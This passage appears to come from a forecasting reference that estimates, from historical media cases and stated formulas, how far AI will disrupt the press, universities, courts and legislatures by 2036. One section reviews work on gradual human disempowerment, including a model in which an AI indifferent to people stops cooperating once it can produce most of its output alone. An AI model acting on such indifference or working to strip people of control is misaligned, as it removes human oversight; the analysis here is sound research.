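| Radio | 2 → 2 | 1 → 1 | 1 → 2 | 1 → 1 |
| Television | 1 → 3 | 1 → 1 | 1 → 2 | 2 → 2 |
| Internet | 2 → 3 | 2 → 2 | 2 → 2 | 2 → 2 |
| Social media | 2 → 3 | 1 → 2 | 2 → 2 | 2 → 2 |

| Level | Cases after 14 years | Share | Cases today | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 17% | 1 | 4% |
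| 1 | 9 | 39% | 5 | 22% |
| 2 | 9 | 39% | 13 | 57% |
| 3 | 1 | 4% | 4 | 17% |
| 4 | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0% |

Nine of the 23 cases moved up after the 14-year mark, so we should forecast less change by 2036 than AI may eventually cause.

AI has already reached level 2 in at least three of the institutions. The Associated Press gave its journalists rules on generative AI in August 2023, universities have changed how they examine students, and California's courts have had to adopt AI rules. Congress is a less clear case, because the House has reversed its ban on one AI assistant. Levels 0 and 1 are therefore unlikely for most of the institutions, so the forecast is mainly about whether AI will go beyond level 2. Ten of the older cases were at level 2 or higher after 14 years, and only one of those, the case of the telegraph and the press, was at level 3.

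### Fast adoption and fast responses

The four technologies with comparable figures don't show that fast adoption makes institutions respond sooner. The ones that reached half of Americans fastest did not have the shortest response lags.

| Technology | Years to reach half of Americans | Response lag: press | Universities | Courts | Legislatures | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio | 11 | 13 | None | 26 | None | Over 26 |
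| Internet | 12 | 8 | 10 | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| Television | 13 | 35 | None | 15 | 11 | 25 |
| Social media | 14 | 12 | 16 | 12 | 11 | 12 |

"None" means that the institution never made a level 2 change, which counts as longer than any recorded lag when calculating the median. Radio spread fastest and got the slowest response. The rank correlation between speed of adoption and speed of response is −0.4, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. It is −0.6 if television is dated from 1946. Four technologies are too few for either figure to be good evidence that fast adoption delays a response. Even a perfect match would occur by chance one time in 24.

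Printing fits the expected pattern, since it spread slowly and institutions took decades or centuries to respond. The telegraph is an exception, because newspapers responded to it within a year.

Institutions often act before the public has adopted a technology. Eight of the 13 responses in the table came before half of Americans were using the technology, because a court or newsroom reacts to what its own lawyers or reporters are doing.

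Newer technologies got more responses. Three institutions made no level 2 change in response to the telegraph, two made none in response to radio, and one made none in response to television. Every institution made such a change in response to both the internet and social media. Better records may explain part of this, since a minor rule from 1997 is much easier to find than one from 1850. Institutions' quick responses to AI continue the trend, but they are a poor guide to how deep the change will go. Outside the press, institutions responded within 12 years in six cases, and none of the six has gone beyond level 2.

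### How little a clean record proves

None of the 23 cases has reached level 4. Two formulas show how much reassurance that offers. The first is the rule of succession, which the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace introduced in the eighteenth century. If an outcome occurred s times in n cases, the chance that it occurs in the next case is:

(s + 1) / (n + 2)

With no collapses in 23 cases, the rule gives a probability of 1/25, or 4%. It in effect adds one imaginary collapse and one imaginary survival to the record. The rule follows from treating every probability between 0 and 1 as equally likely before looking at any cases.

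The second formula gives an upper bound. If each case has a probability p of collapse, the chance of seeing none in n independent cases is (1 − p)^n. The bound is the value of p at which a clean record would be a 5% fluke:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

With 23 cases, the upper bound on the collapse rate is 12%, so a forecaster could not use this record to rule out that one in ten institutions collapses when it meets a new information technology.

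Both calculations treat the cases as independent, which they are not. A standard correction for cases that come in groups is:

effective number of cases = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here m is the average number of cases per technology (about 3.8), and r measures, from 0 to 1, how strongly the outcomes for one technology resemble each other. Nobody knows r for collapse, because no collapse has occurred. If r is 1, each technology counts as only one case.

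| Resemblance within a technology | Effective number of cases | Laplace's estimate | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (r = 0) | 23 | 4% | 12% |
| Moderate (r = 0.5) | About 9.5 | 9% | 27% |
| Complete (r = 1) | 6 | 12.5% | 39% |

Much of the 12.5% comes from the formula rather than from the historical cases, because Laplace's rule gives 50% when there are no cases. Freitas-Groff used a correction that adds half a case of each outcome instead of a whole one, which gives 2% for 23 cases and 7% for six. The upper bound doesn't depend on the choice of correction.

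If we count years instead of cases, the 23 pairings add up to about 3,500 years without a collapse, which would put the upper bound on the risk in any ten-year period below 1%. But half of those years come from printing, and this method assumes that printing is as likely to destroy the courts this year as it was in 1500. Adding the copying of books by hand and the Catholic Church to the record raises Laplace's estimate from 4% to 2/27, or 7%.

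### Similarity weights and disputed codes

A forecaster can give more weight to technologies they think more closely resemble AI. For example, cases involving the internet and social media might count fully because, like AI, they reached people through general-purpose devices. Printing might count half because, like AI, it made documents cheap to produce, and the telegraph, radio and television might count a quarter each.

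The coding sections also identified several codes that another historian might change. Lowering the disputed codes would put the telegraph, television and social media at level 2 for the press and reduce two early codes for legislatures. Raising them would put printing at level 3 today for universities, courts and legislatures, and the internet at level 3 for universities. It would also raise television's early codes for the press and the courts.

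| Version | Level 2 or higher after 14 years | Level 3 after 14 years | Level 3 today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 43% | 4% | 17% |
| Similarity weights | 62% | 2% | 20% |
| Disputed codes lowered | 35% | 0% | 4% |
| Disputed codes raised | 52% | 4% | 35% |

The share at level 3 after 14 years hardly changes with different coding choices, while the share at level 3 today ranges from 4% to 35%. A claim about what AI will have done by 2036 therefore depends less on those choices than a claim about its eventual effect.

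Weighting makes the level 4 estimate less certain, because a record that relies mainly on two technologies contains less information. If the weighted cases are independent, they contain as much information as about 16 equally weighted ones, so Laplace's estimate is 5% and the upper bound is 17%. If each technology counts once, they contain as much as about four, so the estimate is 16% and the upper bound is 50%.

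The difference between institutions is larger than the effect of any of these adjustments. After 14 years, one of the five press cases was at level 3, compared with none of the 18 cases from the other three institutions. Laplace's rule gives a probability of 29% (2/7) for the press and 5% (1/20) for each of the others. Pooling the other three assumes they are about equally hard to disrupt. Using only each institution's own six cases would give 12.5% (1/8).

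### Doing the work as well as carrying it

Using those base rates means treating AI as another medium. The main reason to depart from them is that AI can also do some of an institution's own work.

AI is also improving very quickly. The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., October 2025) tests AI agents on real freelance projects and measures how often people judge their work at least as good as a professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% when the index was introduced. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for its model Claude Fable 5.2. AI will probably be able to do far more in 2036 than it can today, unlike television sets, which did much the same thing in 1955 as in 1941.

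The internet improved too, and newspapers lost most of their advertising only after broadband had spread, so later improvements can matter more than the original invention. But AI can take over a freelance project more easily than an institution's work, because the client wants a finished product and usually doesn't mind who made it. People in a lawsuit also want the decision to come from someone with the authority to make it, and improving a model doesn't give it that authority.

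### Hartzog and Silbey against Perlman

Hartzog and Silbey think that AI damages institutions even when it works well. Their argument uses the idea of an affordance, a property of an object that encourages a particular use, such as a mug's handle, which encourages people to lift it. In their view, AI encourages people to hand over tasks and judgments to it, and this harms an institution in three ways.

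The first is the loss of expertise. Hartzog and Silbey conclude that AI harms the institution whether its answers are right or wrong. When the answers are right, staff get less practice and stop passing on what they know to their successors, and when they are wrong, somebody has to find and repair the mistakes.

AI also removes the points at which people can object. In one hypothetical case, a taxpayer receives a bill for $100,000 from a system that no official can explain. The taxpayer can't contest reasons that nobody knows, and the tax office can't learn from the dispute. Software also doesn't refuse orders on principle, as the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov did when he declined to report what turned out to be a false warning of an American missile attack.

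Finally, people who deal with machines deal less with each other. Hartzog and Silbey cite a survey about "workslop", AI output that creates extra work for whoever receives it. Of those who had received some, 42% saw the colleague who sent it as less trustworthy and 37% as less intelligent.

Some of the argument is out of date. Hartzog and Silbey write that AI only looks backwards and rarely produces an original idea, but AI systems have since solved well-known open problems in mathematics. Their conclusion is no less likely, because the better AI gets, the harder it is for a hospital or a court to justify paying people to reach the same answer more slowly.

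Their best real example is the Department of Government Efficiency, which used AI to monitor federal employees and to combine data that agencies had deliberately kept apart. It shows how leaders can use AI to weaken an institution. But a government that wants to dismiss experts can do so without AI, so the example is weaker evidence that AI itself does the damage.

Andrew Perlman, the dean of Suffolk University Law School, replied in January 2026 that Hartzog and Silbey never say what they are comparing AI with. According to the abstract in Indisputably's *Will AI Destroy Institutions?*, he thinks they compare it with ideal institutions, where courts are always accountable and universities are devoted to free inquiry. Hartzog and Silbey concede that institutions have been "fragile and ineffective for some time", but Perlman wants them to ask when AI might help with those failings.

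The choice of baseline can change whether AI legal help looks beneficial or harmful. Paul Horwitz, who reviewed both papers for Jotwell, quotes Perlman's point that comparing flawed AI help with a competent lawyer is different from comparing it with no help. The second comparison is the realistic one for people who would have sued without a lawyer anyway, although AI may still leave some of them worse off by encouraging hopeless claims.

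Perlman is right that a forecast has to compare the institutions of 2036 with what they would have been without AI. Newspapers, at least, would have been in poor shape anyway. But his reply doesn't refute the claim that people lose skills they stop using, because a flawed institution can lose expertise as easily as a good one.

Horwitz thinks the objection is partly beside the point, because Hartzog and Silbey are arguing for precaution against a loss that could be irreversible, while Perlman is weighing harms against benefits. That is a disagreement about policy rather than probability. A 2% chance of losing the courts might justify strict rules without changing the forecast. Horwitz also suspects that AI is speeding up a decline that began earlier, as staff and students lost respect for institutional roles. If so, much of the damage in 2036 will have several causes, and a coder will have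 trouble deciding how much to attribute to AI.

The forecast also depends on how much of the damage is built into the technology. *Is AI a Death Sentence for Civic Institutions?* (Rozenshtein, Silbey and Hartzog, 2026) discusses the case for AI tools designed for one particular institution. If such tools would do less harm than general-purpose chatbots, the outcome depends partly on what institutions buy and how they use it, and "death sentence" is too strong.

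### Whether institutions need people

In 2025, the AI researcher Jan Kulveit and his co-authors described what they call gradual disempowerment, in which people could lose influence without any machine seizing power. They argued that states, economies and cultures have served human interests partly because they needed human labour and thought. For example, a government that depends on taxes from workers has a reason to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content. That reason weakens if AI does the work.

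Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, turns a similar idea into a model. People and AI divide a fixed stock of resources. AI makes each unit of resources s times as productive in human hands, so people need a share of only 1/s to be as well off as before. The AI can produce a fraction θ of its full output without human help. If it cares nothing for people and they can't impose costs on it, both sides can gain from cooperating only when:

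θ < 1 − (the larger of 1/s and the share needed to keep human labour and institutions going)

Suppose AI makes resources five times as productive and human institutions need 10% of them to keep going. People then need a fifth of the resources to be no worse off. An AI that hands over a fifth keeps 80% of its full output, so it gains from the deal only if it would produce less than 80% alone. Once it can produce 90% alone, no division leaves both sides better off. People can still get a good deal if they can make the AI sufficiently worse off, or if it cares about them.

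This supports the logic of the dependence argument, but not its timing. The model assumes that people lose their leverage as AI improves. Mohseni also sets out opposing views. The economics writer Noah Smith thinks most people might keep well-paid work even if AI is better at everything, because the supply of AI is limited. He makes an exception if it becomes profitable to divert energy from feeding people to running machines. Matthew Barnett argues that an AI that no longer needs people also has less reason to harm them.

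In *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, Tom Davidson objects to the economic part of the argument because people who lose their wages can still own shares, and governments can tax what AI earns. He thinks the convincing versions of the scenario either need AI that doesn't do what people want or end with a few people holding power. He guesses that the remaining versions, in which well-behaved AI leaves everyone powerless, are about ten times less likely than either of those.

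One reply is that the value of shares depends on a state's willingness to protect their owners, and that people can keep formal power without real control. British tax officials still collect revenue in the king's name, but he has no say in how the government spends it. The example is less reassuring for those who expect a quiet transition, because English kings lost much of their power through civil war and revolution.

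The outcome that Davidson considers more likely is not much better for a legislature than the one he doubts. If a president or a few companies could use AI to run the government without the cooperation of voters, civil servants and soldiers, Congress could lose much of its power even though some people were still in charge.

He also argues that a gradual problem gives people time to notice it and respond. That is often true of courts and legislatures, which can change their own rules. But newspapers had plenty of warning about the internet and could not replace the advertising they lost, because the warning didn't give them anything else to sell.

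Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises the scenario for including only feedback that makes matters worse. In his view, Kulveit and his co-authors describe a society sliding towards disaster with hardly any opposition, although people who expect to lose from a technology usually organise against it, as newspaper publishers did against radio. But opposition doesn't always protect institutions. Jedlička expects trajectories to branch, reverse or change suddenly, and thinks fear of advanced AI could itself cause major disruption. His criticism supports forecasting a wider range of outcomes more than it supports a milder forecast.

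The mechanism is unlikely to have taken full effect by 2036. Income and payroll taxes bring in more than four-fifths of federal revenue, so Congress still depends on people having jobs. Universities are more exposed, because many students pay for a degree mainly to get a better-paid job. They could lose those students as soon as employers stop paying extra for graduates, long before the state stops needing workers.

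### The forecast

The figures below are this reference's own illustration. They combine two ways in which AI could take an institution to level 3 or 4. It could act as earlier media did, for which the record supplies a base rate, or it could take over a large part of the institution's main work. If the two are independent:

chance of level 3 or 4 = 1 − (1 − a) × (1 − c × k)

Here a is the base rate after 14 years, and c is the chance that by the early 2030s AI can do a large part of the institution's main work well enough. The last term, k, is the chance that the people who pay for the institution or give it authority then let AI take over that work by the end of 2036.

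| Institution | a: base rate | c: AI is capable | k: people accept it | Chance of level 3 or 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press | 29% | 80% | 45% | 54% |
| Universities | 5% | 80% | 25% | 24% |
| Courts | 5% | 80% | 8% | 11% |
| Legislatures | 5% | 80% | 5% | 9% |

For universities, the second route has a chance of 0.8 × 0.25, or 20%. The chance of avoiding both routes is 0.95 × 0.80, or 76%, so the chance of at least one is 24%.

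Only the base rates come from counting cases. The 80% is a judgment based on how fast AI is improving. The values of k reflect who has to agree to the change. Readers can switch from a newspaper to a chatbot without asking anyone, while a new credential needs the approval of employers and often of a licensing board. Letting AI decide court cases would take new laws and probably a constitutional fight. Disrupting Congress would require its members to give up their power or lose it to somebody else.

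Level 4 needs a separate judgment. Even if AI caused every newspaper closure from now on, only about 1,500 of the remaining 5,400 papers would close by the end of 2036 at the latest rate. The press could still reach level 4 if chatbots took over its role, or if many papers failed at once. Colleges are closing even more slowly. For courts and legislatures, the 4% to 12.5% from Laplace's rule seems too high over ten years, because replacing either would take a constitutional amendment or the breakdown of constitutional government.

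| Institution | Level 0 or 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press | 2% (1–5%) | 44% (15–55%) | 49% (40–72%) | 5% (2–12%) |
| Universities | 2% (1–5%) | 74% (55–85%) | 22% (12–40%) | 2% (1–5%) |
| Courts | 3% (1–6%) | 86% (75–92%) | 10% (6–19%) | 1% (0.5–2%) |
| Legislatures | 15% (5–30%) | 76% (55–88%) | 8% (5–15%) | 1% (0.5–2%) |

The ranges show how the forecasts change under other reasonable assumptions and are not statistical confidence intervals. The four forecasts also shouldn't be multiplied together, because a very capable AI would raise the risk for all four institutions at once.

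### Which assumption matters most

Changing one assumption at a time gives the following chances of level 3 or 4.

| Change | Press | Universities | Courts | Legislatures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54% | 24% | 11% | 9% |
| AI acts only as earlier media did | 29% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| c between 50% and 95% | 45–59% | 17–28% | 9–12% | 7–10% |
| k lower or higher | 43–69% | 13–43% | 7–20% | 7–16% |
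| a from each institution's own cases today | 82% | 30% | 18% | 16% |

In the fourth row, k runs from 25% to 70% for the press, 10% to 50% for universities, 3% to 20% for courts and 2% to 15% for legislatures. The last row uses today's codes instead of the codes after 14 years, and no longer pools universities, courts and legislatures.

For universities, courts and legislatures, the forecast depends most on k, whether people accept AI in the institution's place. Further progress in AI matters less, because the illustration already assumes that AI will probably be capable enough. Even someone certain that it will be should give courts and legislatures a low chance of reaching level 3 if they think judges and legislators will keep their legal powers.

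For the press, the choice of base rate matters most. Using today's codes raises the chance from 54% to 82%, but it assumes that AI will do in 14 years what television and the internet took longer to do. That assumption is reasonable if AI summaries keep reducing visits to news sites, because newspapers have much less advertising to protect them than they had in 2003.
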